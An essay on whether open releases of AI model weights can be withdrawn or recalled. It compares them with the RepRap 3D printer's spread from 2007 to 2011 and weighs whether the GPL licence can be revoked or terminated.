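# Can an open release be taken back? The RepRap 3D printer as a test case for recalling AI model weights

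## What it would mean to take back a release

An open release is the publication of a design, program or data file on terms that let anyone copy and use it. In artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase mostly refers to models that developers put online for anyone to download and run. Whether a publisher can reverse such a release matters most before it happens, because a publisher who cannot undo a mistake has to do all the checking beforehand. If mistakes can be undone, the publisher may release first and correct later, and an error causes only the harm that occurs in between.

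Some AI developers already assume in their planning that a release cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models for download. It recommends a lower danger threshold for downloadable models than for models that stay on the developer's servers, so an ability acceptable in a hosted model may be too risky to publish. For medium-risk models, it advises opening access in stages or only to vetted researchers. It has no step for the developer to take back a published model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, and leaves the response to the wider field, including hosting sites.

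How much of this caution is warranted depends on what is irreversible. RepRap, a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts, is an older open release that offers a comparison. Its inventors gave the designs away, and Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that people had built about 4,500 machines in two and a half years.

### Weights, designs and machines

An AI model that writes text consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using examples, until the calculation they define gives useful results. The developer then stores them in files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned.

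Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at a lower precision of one byte each. Either version fits on a portable hard drive.

Weights alone are not enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the publisher also supplies the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone who wants to keep a working copy has to keep those as well.

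An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and users reach it over the internet through a chat page or an API, which lets other software send it requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven grades of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. Reversal depends on whether a copy of the weights has left the developer's control. Until that happens, the developer can cut off any or all users, or change the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, even if the developer releases a repaired version, it cannot be sure that users will install it.

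Copies also spread beyond the publisher. A mirror is a copy of a file that someone other than the publisher keeps online, and anybody who has downloaded the file can set one up. People also post derivatives, which are models made by altering a released one, for example through further training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The number of downloads isn't the number of people who have the model, but it gives an idea of how many places a recall might have to reach.

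A design file for a machine, by contrast, describes the parts and how they fit together, so a person who copies it has instructions but still no machine. The Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA) notes in its *Open Source Hardware (OSHW) Definition 1.0* that hardware differs from software because making a physical object always takes physical resources. RepRap only narrows this gap. The project's stated goal was to give away a machine whose owner could cheaply and easily make another for someone else, but the printer cannot make its own electronic chips, and each new printer takes plastic and labour.

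A recall of RepRap would have had to cover both the design files and the printers already in workshops, whereas a recall of a model has to cover only files, though they may be anywhere. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running it still requires a large enough computer, but that is general-purpose equipment which people buy for many other reasons.

### Five outcomes

"Taking back" a release can mean at least five different results, and a misprinted recipe illustrates all of them. In August 2008, the Swedish food magazine *Matmagasinet* printed an apple cake recipe that called for 20 nutmeg nuts instead of two pinches of nutmeg. Four adults who ate a cake made from the recipe had dizziness and headaches, according to The Local's *Swedish magazine's recipe mistake poisons four* (2008). They soon felt better.

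Withdrawal means that the publisher stops offering the file or the service. *Matmagasinet* did this when it pulled its 10,000 shop copies. The news report called this a recall, as people commonly do, but the UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA) distinguishes the two. In the FSA's *Food incidents, product withdrawals and recalls*, a withdrawal removes unsafe food before it has reached consumers, while a recall also involves telling consumers to return the food or dispose of it. By that definition, removing unsold magazines from shops is a withdrawal.

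A takedown happens when a hosting site removes copies that other people have posted. If a reader had typed the nutmeg recipe into a cooking forum, the forum's owner could have deleted the post, whether or not the magazine asked. A takedown requires somebody to find the copy and the site to cooperate.

In a recall, people who already have copies return them to the publisher, delete them or disable them. Recalling the recipe would have required 50,000 subscribers to return the issue or tear out the page. *Matmagasinet* instead sent them a letter warning that high doses of nutmeg can cause poisoning. A warning like this may prevent the harm, but it leaves the copies with the readers.

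Even recalls of ordinary goods are incomplete. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives US Consumer Product Safety Commission figures for 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. The overall correction rate was 65 percent, including stock that manufacturers, distributors and shops still held. Recalls in which the company contacted owners directly worked best.

Both findings suggest that files would be hard to recall. *Matmagasinet* had its subscribers' addresses, whereas a publisher of weights may know who downloaded the file from its own page but has no list of the people who got copies from those downloaders. Recalling two out of three faulty toasters removes about two thirds of the danger, but deleting two thirds of the copies of a file may barely reduce the danger, because everyone who still has a copy can make more.

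Restriction of use leaves the copies where they are, but law or a lack of equipment keeps people from using them. The magazine's editor, Ulla Cocke, at first counted on this kind of restriction. She told reporters that the staff thought a warning would be enough, partly because the cake would taste horrible and partly because so much nutmeg is hard to get. She was probably right about most readers, but at least one cook found the nutmeg anyway. A legal version would limit how much nutmeg a shop may sell to one customer.

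Reversal of the capability is the most demanding outcome, because it requires that nobody can still do what the release made possible, whether with the released artefact or an equivalent one. This was never possible for the cake. Even if every copy of the magazine had been destroyed, nutmeg would still be poisonous in large amounts, and any cook could still put 20 nutmegs into an apple cake.

An attempt to take back a release can achieve one of these outcomes without achieving the others. A shortage of nutmeg works even if nobody returns a magazine, and people would keep the capability even if every magazine came back. It is therefore fair to judge an attempt by which of the five outcomes it achieved and for whom, since a measure can stop one group and miss another. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious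 users, but that motivated ones can still get a copy if somebody has stored it or posted it elsewhere.

### The claim that nobody can recall published weights

The usual view is that the open release of a model is final. Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." People on different sides of the argument over open weights accept this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw weights after release. In the same statement, he denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal and supports open weights, grants in *Responsibility follows control* that release is "effectively irreversible" and calls this the strongest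 argument for restricting it. He still thinks a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

Buytaert's and Z.AI's concessions carry some weight because they help the other side. But all these writers mainly infer their claim from the fact that anyone can copy files and the copies work without the publisher. That is a good argument, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what happened when publishers or courts tried to take back a release. Casper and colleagues, who state the claim more carefully than most, write that ending service can make a model much less accessible, but that there is no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing existing copies. On their account, only a recall fails, while a withdrawal or a takedown may achieve a good deal.

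The claim also runs together two things that can come apart, the survival of the files and the survival of the capability.

The files survive as long as anyone keeps a copy, since that person can post it again. Copies also cross borders, so no single country's courts can reach them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this international and irreversible spread as a reason all countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models. A working download link proves that a model has survived, but proving that it has not would require searching every private disk, which nobody can do. Investigators who find no public copy of a withdrawn model have learned that it is hard to get, but they cannot conclude that it is gone.

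Whether the capability survives depends first on equipment. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is available and one that is accessible, meaning that people have the practical means to use it. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even at reduced numerical precision. At early 2025 prices, the processors cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Most people who have the file could not run it at home, although they could rent the machines by the hour, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. So there is some room to restrict the use of the largest models while their files remain in circulation, but almost none for small ones.

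Deleting every copy of a model would also change little if another model could do the same work. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so an ability that is rare when a model comes out may be common a year later. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues regard this risk as minimal where a model repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It follows, though they do not say so, that recalling such a model would remove very little risk. A recall would be worth most in the first months, while the model has no equal, and whoever carried it out would then have to find copies that people had only just made.

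### What RepRap can and cannot test

Nobody tried to recall RepRap, so its history is evidence about how the design spread. It can show how fast copies spread once strangers could make them, whether those strangers still needed the original publisher, and how soon altered versions replaced the first one. From these facts we can estimate how long the inventors would have had before a recall meant tracing thousands of people they had never met.

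We can't tell from the RepRap's history whether a recall would have succeeded, because no publisher, court or government tried one. The pace at which the printer spread also doesn't carry over directly to AI models. Every new RepRap needed parts and somebody to assemble them, while a new copy of a model needs only disk space and a connection. If the printer's inventors had a year or two to act, the publisher of a model may have far less. Evidence about recall itself has to come from releases that somebody did try to take back, including printable gun files and several AI models.

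## How RepRap spread, 2007 to 2010

RepRap is short for "replicating rapid prototyper", and rapid prototyping is an older name for 3D printing. *Mechanical Generation* (Power, 2008), an article for the magazine *Seed*, dates the idea to 2004. That year Adrian Bowyer, a senior lecturer in mechanical engineering at the University of Bath in England, realised that a 3D printer could make parts for another 3D printer. Companies had been selling 3D printers for years, but even in 2010 the cheapest proprietary one cost about $9,900. Jones and colleagues, who include Bowyer, put the cost of materials at €500 for their first model, Darwin, and €350 for its successor, Mendel. A hobbyist could afford that, and the instructions were free.

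### How the printer works

A RepRap builds objects out of melted plastic. A computer first divides a digital model of the object into thin horizontal slices. A motor in the printer then pushes a 3-millimetre plastic filament into a heated chamber, and the melted plastic comes out of a nozzle half a millimetre wide. The nozzle draws the outline of the lowest slice on a flat base and fills it in with zigzag lines. The gap between nozzle and base then widens slightly, and the nozzle draws the next slice on top, where the hot plastic welds to the layer below.

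Darwin's frame was a cube of threaded steel rods, about half a metre on each side, held together by printed plastic parts. The base was a piece of fibreboard, and the power supply from an old PC could run the whole machine. Ordinary hardware shops sold nearly everything the printer could not make, apart from the motors and electronics.

The RepRap team wanted as many people as possible to be able to build a copy, so any part the printer could not make had to be cheap and sold worldwide. The team ruled out printing methods that need a laser, because lasers are expensive and a printer is unlikely ever to make one. It also ruled out inkjet heads, partly because their manufacturers sometimes fit chips that prevent refilling. As a side effect of these choices, few of the parts came from a supplier who could have stopped the project by refusing to sell.

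The plastic was a harder problem because ABS, which is common and cheap, shrinks as it cools, and the bottom of a large part curls away from the base. Commercial printers avoid this by working inside an oven at about 70°C. The RepRap team tried enclosing the part in a roasting bag filled with hot air from a hair dryer, which stopped the curling, but the bag kept getting caught in the mechanism. Meanwhile Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, was testing polylactic acid, a plastic made from plants, for environmental reasons. Parts printed in it stayed almost flat at room temperature, so people could print large ones at home without an oven.

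### What "self-replicating" meant

Jones and colleagues use "replication" as an engineer would, to mean making a copy that matches the original within stated tolerances and works just as well. They class RepRap as an assisted self-replicator, meaning it does part of the work of copying itself and needs people for the rest. They call a machine autotrophic if it can copy itself from raw materials without help, and nobody had built one.

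The printer made 48 percent of its own parts by count, leaving out nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners made up 73 percent of all the pieces in the machine, so the printed parts were 13 percent of the total. The builder bought everything else and put the machine together by hand. In his thesis, *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), Ed Sells, one of Bowyer's research students, thought the printer unlikely to make its own motors, cable, heating element and some of its electronics until the far future.

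Power's article gave the impression that RepRap made more of its own parts than the part counts show. He wrote that it made all of them except screws, a battery, a motor and grease. He also quoted Terry Wohlers, a consultant to the 3D printing industry, who rightly objected that the printer made a relatively small percentage of its parts, and that these were the easier ones.

Still, the printed parts mattered out of proportion to their 13 percent share. Bolts were easy to buy, but Darwin's brackets had unusual shapes, so a builder had to get them from someone with a machine that could make them. The first builders needed another way to get them.

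### Why Bowyer gave the design away

Bowyer started from biology. Most research on self-copying machines had tried to make them as independent as possible, yet nearly all living things rely on other species to survive and breed. Jones and colleagues use the example of red clover, which rewards bees with nectar for carrying its pollen. In their scheme, the printer would rely on people as clover relies on bees. Machines can make accurate parts all day but are clumsy at putting them together, so people, who are good with their hands, would assemble the copies. In return, they would get other useful things that the printer can make, such as coat hooks and sandals.

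The same reasoning led him to charge nothing for the design. A flower gives up nectar, which takes resources to produce, but it does not restrict the copying of its genes. A mutation that made the genes harder to copy would leave fewer descendants. Bowyer concluded that a printer would spread best if the information needed to build it was free.

Bowyer also made an economic argument in a conference talk, *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Bowyer, 2006). If he sold somebody a self-copying machine for €1,000, the buyer could make copies and sell them for €900. The next owners could charge €800, and so on down to the cost of the materials. He argued that no company would want to sell such a machine, because it would only ever sell one. He chose the GNU General Public License (GPL) so that no one, "especially not me", would have control over the technology. The license requires people who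 distribute improved versions to share them on the same terms.

Bowyer gave up control on purpose, though he thought he had little choice. In 2008, when RepRap had barely begun to spread, he told Power that he would have had to give the machine away in any case, because "as soon as one of them is out there you've lost control over it". He proved right about control but not about the economics, since two companies later sold thousands of RepRap-type printers.

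### The first hundred machines

The team released the Darwin design in March 2007, according to 3D Printing Journal's *09-23-2008*. A history page on the RepRap project's wiki gives a running total of the machines from that spring onward. Bowyer, who appears to have written the page, warns that the totals are just guesses.

| Date | Event | Guessed total |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2007 | The Bath team finishes the first Darwin | 1 |
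| 30 September 2007 | Vik Olliver finishes the second, in New Zealand | 3 |
| Around Christmas 2007 | People start making wooden and laser-cut copies | 8 |
| 21 February 2008 | Team member Zach Smith gets his Darwin working | 20 |
| April 2008 | Chris Palmer starts printing Darwin parts on a home-made printer | 60 |
| 29 May 2008 | First true replication | 100 |
| Summer 2009 | The team introduces Mendel | 400 |
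| Summer 2010 | No event given | 1,500 |
| Spring 2011 | Palmer alone has made over 100 RepRaps for other people | 4,000 |

These guesses are rough even for the early days, when there were few machines to count. The page lists three machines on the day that Olliver finished "the second Darwin" and about eight around Christmas 2007, but Jones and colleagues count four at the start of 2008. They say all four came from commercial prototyping machines, so they may have left out copies made in other ways.

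Those other ways account for much of the early growth. The team printed the plastic parts of the first Darwin on a Stratasys Dimension, a commercial 3D printer. In the summer of 2007 it used the same machine to make four or five more sets and sent them to team members around the world. The Bath laboratory also gave a set to Ian Adkins of the British company Bits From Bytes. He made silicone moulds from the parts and began selling copies of Darwin cast in polyurethane. By 22 February 2008, Ponoko, a company that cuts parts to order, had a laser-cut version.

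RepRap builders use the name RepStrap, from "bootstrap", for a printer that cannot make much of itself but can print the parts of a RepRap. Someone who could not get printed brackets could build a RepStrap out of wood and print the brackets on it. A father and son, Bruce and Nick Wattendorf, cut the RepRap design itself from wood and got it working. In spring 2008, when many of the wooden and moulded machines were running, their owners began to print RepRap parts on them.

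A RepRap first copied itself on 29 May 2008. At 14:00 Universal Time, a new machine at the University of Bath finished its first job, a tensioner for one of its own timing belts, which took about 20 minutes. Another RepRap had printed all of the new machine's other plastic parts. The accounts agree on the date but differ on which RepRap printed those parts. Jones and colleagues identify it as the first Darwin. According to the history page, it was Olliver's machine in New Zealand, and he brought the copy to Bath for its final test.

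By then there were already about 100 machines, according to a guess on the history page. Power's article, published that September, also gives a figure of at least 100, "from Brazil to Finland to Israel", and reports that Bowyer and his colleagues no longer knew how many there were. The article is only weak confirmation, because both figures probably come from the project itself. Power's figure is also consistent with a burst of copying over the summer, but the history page gives a figure of about 60 machines for April, before any RepRap had copied itself.

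The early spread therefore seems to have come more from published files and ordinary workshops than from self-printing. Printing played a role, since RepStraps had printed some of the parts by May, but the history page doesn't break its totals down by method. Anyone with the files and access to a saw, a mould or a laser cutter could make parts without waiting for an existing RepRap to print them.

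In November 2008 Wade Bortz, a builder in Canada, was the first to sell a complete set of parts he had printed on a RepRap. The buyers, Liav Koren and Michael Bartosik of Toronto, paid him with a case of dark ale. Around the summer of 2009, Palmer and many others began producing sets in quantity and selling them on eBay and elsewhere.

### Counting the machines

Anyone could build a RepRap without telling the project, so Jones and colleagues used sales of electronics kits, which most builders had to buy, to set a lower limit of 3,000 machines in 2010. Some people made their own electronics, so the team raised its estimate to about 4,500 machines, a figure it called conservative. It did not explain how it arrived at the additional 1,500.

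Even the lower limit assumes that every kit became a printer, and some probably did not. One reader commented on a 2011 blog post about home-built printers that they had struggled with the plastic-feeding mechanism of their Bits From Bytes kit and were giving up on it.

The project's website also invited builders to mark their location on a map. Only a small fraction did so, and a few placed themselves in the ocean to keep their location private, so nobody could have used the map to find the owners for a recall.

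Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 4,500 were self-printed RepRaps rather than RepStraps. Sales figures from the two main companies suggest that a large share were RepStraps. MakerBot, an American company co-founded by Zach Smith, sold 750 printers in 2009 and 2,300 in 2010, according to a post by another co-founder, Bre Pettis, quoted in Stevenson's *10,000 MakerBots?* (2011). Bits From Bytes shipped the second-most 3D printers of any manufacturer in 2009, according to a statement quoted in Fabbaloo's *Why 3D Systems Chose BfB* (2010). Its main product was the RapMan, a version of Darwin redesigned for laser-cut acrylic. Forrest Higgs, an early RepRap team member, estimated in Technocratic Anarchist's *Sampo return of Darwin* (2011) that more than 2,000 Darwin clones were in use, most of them RapMans.

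Together these figures come to about 5,000 machines by April 2011. They end several months later than the estimate of 4,500, so the two totals are not directly comparable. But unless the "conservative" estimate was much too low, there could have been only a modest number of self-printed machines in 2010.

In a recall, the two companies could probably have contacted the first buyers of several thousand printers directly, as the most effective consumer recalls do, because a company that posts a kit has the buyer's address. They could not have reached people who had built a machine from downloaded files or got their parts from a kit owner, since both companies' printers could make all the printed parts of a RepRap.

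Higgs's experience helps explain why so many people bought a kit. He had been designing his own printer, and in 2009 he estimated it would take another six months to get it working. He wanted to design things with a printer rather than keep building one, so he bought a RapMan. It arrived as a flat pack with several sacks of nuts and bolts, and he found the assembly daunting. He had since run it for more than 3,000 hours, but he doubted that many owners would follow Bowyer and Palmer in printing whole sets of parts "day after day and week after week". He thought most wanted a RepRap to make other things.

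If Higgs was right, Bowyer's economic argument failed because most buyers never competed with the company that sold them the machine. Most owners used their machines but did little to copy them, and a few enthusiasts did much of the copying. By spring 2011 Palmer had made more than 100 RepRaps for other people, and the history page's writer had made more than 50. Together they had made nearly 4 percent of all RepRaps, if the page's guess of 4,000 machines is right.

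### How fast the number doubled

In his 2006 talk, Bowyer calculated what would happen if every printer could copy itself and make one comb each day. He compared the printers with a factory machine that moulds 10,000 combs an hour, or 240,000 a day. After 18 days, one printer would have become 262,144, and together they would make more combs a day than the factory machine. After about a month, there would be a printer for every person on Earth, though he pointed out that growth would hit resource limits well before then.

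Printing time alone would have allowed roughly this kind of growth, though somewhat slower. *Doubling time*, another page on the RepRap wiki, gives a tentative 36 hours for printing a Mendel's parts. The figures in Jones and colleagues' paper imply about 58 hours, since a Mendel has 1,110 millilitres of printed parts and the printer builds 19 millilitres an hour. The wiki's contributors thought a new generation every week was possible, allowing for assembly and adjustment, if enough people took part and had the materials. At that rate, one machine would become more than eight billion in 33 weeks. The contributors then ask why everyone who wants a RepRap doesn't already have one.

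The number of actual machines took months to double. An increase from four at the start of 2008 to 4,500 two and a half years later is just over ten doublings, or one about every three months. The history page's guesses of 100 machines in May 2008 and 4,000 in spring 2011 give a longer time, with 5.3 doublings in about 35 months, or one every six and a half months. Erik de Bruijn surveyed RepRap builders for his master's thesis at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and he also concluded that the community was doubling every six months (de Bruijn (2010), in *On the Viability of the Open Source Development Model*).

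Part of the gap comes from the starting point, because when only four machines existed, a few people finishing their printers in the same month could double the total. By the history page's guesses, the number of machines grew from 8 to 100 in the first five months of 2008, doubling about every six weeks. After that it doubled every six or seven months.

The rest comes from disagreement about the total. The history page gives 1,500 machines for summer 2010, a third of the 4,500 that Jones and colleagues give for that year. Its author may have left out the companies' kits, but doesn't explain what the count includes. Growth from the page's 100 machines in May 2008 to 4,500 in mid-2010 implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. A range of four to seven months is therefore reasonable for the period after the first replication.

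By these guesses, the number of machines grew fastest before any RepRap had copied itself. This doesn't show that self-copying was unimportant, because small totals are easy to double. But if self-copying had been the main cause of the spread, we would expect growth to have sped up after May 2008, and there is no sign that it did.

A RepRap could print the parts for a copy in two or three days, but the number of printers took several months to double, so printing speed was not what limited growth. An owner first had to decide to print parts for someone else's printer instead of things like coat hooks. Someone then had to buy the motors and electronics, and someone had to be willing to assemble and adjust the new machine.

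### Out of the inventors' hands

The design changed as it spread. The laser-cut version of Darwin appeared less than a year after the release. Mendel followed in 2009 and included many improvements that users had suggested in the project's online forums. It weighed 7 kilograms, half as much as Darwin, and could print larger objects. Darwin owners didn't need new equipment to make one because, as Bowyer had pointed out in 2006, an old and mediocre RepRap can still print the parts of the latest design. By the end of 2009, a recall limited to the Darwin files would have left the files for Mendel, a better printer, available to builders.

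People outside the original team did a growing share of this work. De Bruijn's survey found thousands of modifications to the hardware. In a post about his thesis, *Thesis on the viability of open source development* (2010), he estimated that the community was putting in as much work as 145 to 182 full-time employees and had spent between $382,000 and $478,000 on innovation. For comparison, Power reports that Bowyer built Darwin on a British government grant of $40,000.

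Jones and colleagues end their paper by explaining that it contains no plans for the project's future because they "are no longer in control of it". They expected to go on contributing, but more and more of the developments came from other people, whose next steps they could not predict. By control they meant deciding how the printer develops, and they had chosen a licence that gave everyone a say in that. Losing this control is different from trying and failing to get machines back, but it does mean that by October 2010, less than four years after the release, work on RepRap would have continued even if its inventors had stopped.

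The dates also suggest roughly how long a recall of the machines would have been practical. In the summer of 2007, team members had every Darwin and every set of parts listed on the history page, so a few emails would have reached all the owners. By Christmas, about nine months after the release, strangers were building their own. By September 2008, 18 months after the release, Bowyer didn't know how many machines there were. A recall of the files would have been practical for an even shorter time, if at all, because the team had been publishing its results on the web since 2006 or earlier, before it had a complete printer.

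The recall in this timetable is hypothetical, because nobody attempted one. Vik Olliver thought that even governments would fail. A slide from a talk he prepared with Suz Olliver in about 2012 reads, "Banning hardware by law won't work anymore" (Olliver and Olliver, in *Fabricating Fabricators*). He was an enthusiast making a prediction, and no government tested it by banning RepRap.

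## What the GPL could and could not take back

RepRap's inventors gave up control over how the printer developed, but they still owned the copyright in its design files. A free licence only gives everyone else permission to do things the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying the files. If the owners could cancel that permission, anyone who kept sharing the files would be infringing copyright, and a court could order them to stop.

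The current notice on RepRap's wiki lists the owners as the University of Bath, Adrian Bowyer, the RepRap researchers and other contributors. It places everything the project publishes, including programs, designs, videos and data, under the GPL, "either Version 2 of the Licence, or (at your option) any later version". Bowyer's signature is dated 14 December 2006 and 8 July 2016. Version 2 was still the newest when the team released Darwin in March 2007, and version 3 came out that June.

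### How the permission works and how it ends

Version 2 of the GPL, reproduced in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, lets people copy, modify and distribute a work if they pass on the same rights and the editable source files. Under section 6, anyone who receives a copy automatically gets a licence from the original licensor. A builder who got the Darwin files from a friend therefore had permission from the copyright owners that did not depend on the friend.

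Section 4 of the GPL ends the permission of anyone who breaks the terms, for example by distributing an altered version and refusing to share its source. McGowan's *Legal Aspects of Free and Open Source Software* gives an example with three programmers. A licenses a program to B, who adds some code and sends the result to C. If B then breaks the licence, A can ask a court to stop B from copying or distributing A's code, but C can keep using it as long as C follows the terms.

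The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) lets people who break its rules recover their rights. Someone who stops the violation gets the licence back provisionally, and permanently if the copyright holder does not complain within 60 days. A first-time offender who does receive a complaint has 30 days to correct the violation.

Neither version 2 nor version 3 of the GPL requires someone who breaks its terms to delete anything. They lose the right to copy, modify and distribute the work. Version 2 does not restrict running a program, and under version 3 nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a copy. The GPL therefore let RepRap's copyright holders stop a particular company from distributing the files in breach of the licence, but it would not have required that company to give up its files or printers.

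### Whether the owners could change their minds

Under version 3 of the GPL, the rights last as long as the copyright and "are irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met". Version 2 has no such sentence, so some people have argued that a copyright owner can cancel the license at any time.

The argument flared up in 2018, when the Linux project adopted a code of conduct. *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018) describes suggestions by a few people that contributors who rejected the code of conduct might respond by disrupting Linux's licensing. *The linux devs can rescind their license grant* (2018), a mailing-list thread, contains one such claim and the reply of Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer: "No they can not".

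The argument that the GPL can be revoked relies on how American courts have often treated permission given for free. A landowner who lets neighbours cross a field and gets nothing in return can usually withdraw that permission later, and a free licence with no stated duration looks similar. Section 4 does protect people who received copies "from you", but the licence defines "you" as a licensee. On this reading, the section protects people whose copies came from a licensee who broke the terms, but it doesn't stop the copyright holder from revoking the licence.

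The Software Freedom Conservancy (2018), a charity that supports free software, published a reply by its lawyer, Pamela Chestek. She argued that contributors are licensees too, because contributing to an existing program requires modifying it, and under section 5 anyone who modifies a program accepts all the terms. Section 4 therefore protects everyone who receives their work. If a court rejected that reading, users could still rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that holds people to a promise when others have reasonably acted on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. For example, a business that runs on Linux could suffer badly if it lost the right to use the software.

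Chestek concluded that revocation was "highly unlikely to succeed" but acknowledged gaps. Lawyers generally read *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 appeals court decision, as holding that contributors receive something in exchange for a free licence. But the contributor in that case was arguing for this view, not against it, and Chestek knew of no other decision that had analysed the question in depth. She also noted that a contract without a definable duration can sometimes end on reasonable notice. The Conservancy also has an interest in the answer.

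Her first argument fits Linux contributors, who modify other people's code, better than RepRap's inventors, who wrote the original Darwin design themselves. By 2009, however, the inventors were also modifying other people's work, because they built users' improvements into Mendel. Estoppel would have helped Bits From Bytes, which had built a business on the design, more than someone who had only downloaded the files.

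RepRap's users can also choose a later version of the license, including version 3 with its promise not to revoke. An owner might answer that, under section 14 of version 3, a user's choice of a later version puts no additional obligations on the author. A court would probably side with the users, because the owners so plainly invited everyone to copy the design. Even if the court sided with the owners, each could withdraw only their own work. McGowan compares a shared program to a quilt, and taking the whole of it private would require at least every major contributor to agree.

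Adding conditions later is also difficult. RepRap's current notice encourages people to train AI on its data, but requires them to release all the output under the GPL or a compatible licence. People who received their copies before that clause was added can still rely on the earlier terms. Version 3 of the GPL also allows recipients to remove any "further restriction" added to the licence, and a court might decide that the AI clause is one.

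Two disputes came close to testing whether the GPL could be revoked. In 2000, the toy company Mattel acquired the copyright in cphack, a program that revealed which websites Mattel's filtering software blocked, and planned to use the copyright in court to stop people copying the program. Eben Moglen, the Free Software Foundation's lawyer, told a reporter that nobody could revoke the GPL, according to an article on the Politech mailing list. But a commenter on Slashdot noted that one author had stated on their homepage that cphack was not under the GPL.

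In May 2003, the software company Nullsoft posted WASTE, a program for private file sharing, under the GPL. Its parent company, AOL, had it taken down within about a day, and a notice on Nullsoft's site said that anyone with a copy must destroy it. Other programmers kept the code and continued to develop it, and AOL does not appear to have sued them. The notice described the release as unauthorised, which is different from revoking a licence, because a release without the owner's authority grants no valid licence to revoke. The University of Bath would have struggled to claim that RepRap's release was unauthorised, since the project openly named the university as a copyright owner.

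### The right to cancel after 35 years

American law lets authors end a copyright grant decades after making it, and no licence can remove that power. Congress allowed this in 1976 with bargains in mind like the one in 1938, when Superman's creators sold their rights in him for $130. The rule for grants made since 1978 also covers non-exclusive licences, so Armstrong (2010) concluded in *Shrinking the Commons* that it appears to reach the GPL, even though nobody pressures programmers into giving their work away.

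The author, or certain heirs, can end the grant during a five-year window that opens 35 years after it was made. They must give written notice two to ten years before the grant ends. For a design released in March 2007, the window would run from March 2042 to March 2047, and they could give notice from March 2032. An author cannot give up this right, even in a licence labelled irrevocable.

The rule has considerable limits. It excludes works made for hire, which probably include much of what Bath's staff produced in their jobs. Each volunteer could recover only their own contribution. People could also keep using derivative works made before the termination, presumably including Mendel, a redesign of Darwin, but they could not base new ones on the recovered material.

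It is also unclear whom to notify, because a public licence names no recipients. The legal scholar Lydia Pallas Loren has argued that courts should treat a clear public licence as a partial abandonment of copyright, which the author could not undo. Armstrong thought existing precedent contradicted her argument, and that it would be safer for Congress to exempt such licences from termination. The oldest GPL releases date from 1989, so the window for terminating them began to open in 2024, but no court appears to have ruled on the point.

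A termination's reach outside the United States is also uncertain. In January 2026, a federal appeals court decided in *Vetter v. Resnik* that a songwriter who had cancelled a 1963 grant recovered his rights worldwide, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fifth Circuit Interprets Copyright Termination and Renewal Provisions to Apply Worldwide* reports. The court was applying a separate provision for grants made before 1978, and its decision is binding only in the Fifth Circuit. IP Intelligence Report's *Copyright Termination Without Borders* notes that the earlier view confined terminations to American rights. RepRap's authors worked largely in Britain and New Zealand, so an American termination might have little effect there.

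### Why the licence binds files better than printers

Cancelling the licence would have made it unlawful to copy the files, but people might still have been free to build the printer. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, and generally not how a useful object works. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not stop others from using the system. American law treats drawings of useful articles similarly, so the copyright in a drawing of a printer bracket does not normally include an exclusive right to make the bracket. British copyright law also generally lets people make a functional object from a design document. A separate British design right can protect the object's shape, but for 15 years at most.

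A builder who downloads a file copies it, which requires permission. But someone who already had a RepRap could measure its brackets, draw new ones and print them without copying the file. Copyleft, the rule that people must share modified versions on the same terms, has the same weakness because it applies when somebody distributes an adaptation of the copyrighted files. A company that studied the printer and drew its own version from scratch might have no obligation to the project.

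RepRap's contributors knew about this gap. Another page on the RepRap wiki says that protecting a hardware idea requires a patent, which isn't easy or cheap to get. In RepRap's *GPL4-Proposal* (2010), contributors began rewriting version 3 of the GPL, hoping that a future version would address hardware. An amateur radio group had already tried a separate hardware licence in 2007, the *TAPR Open Hardware License v1.0* (listed by SPDX).

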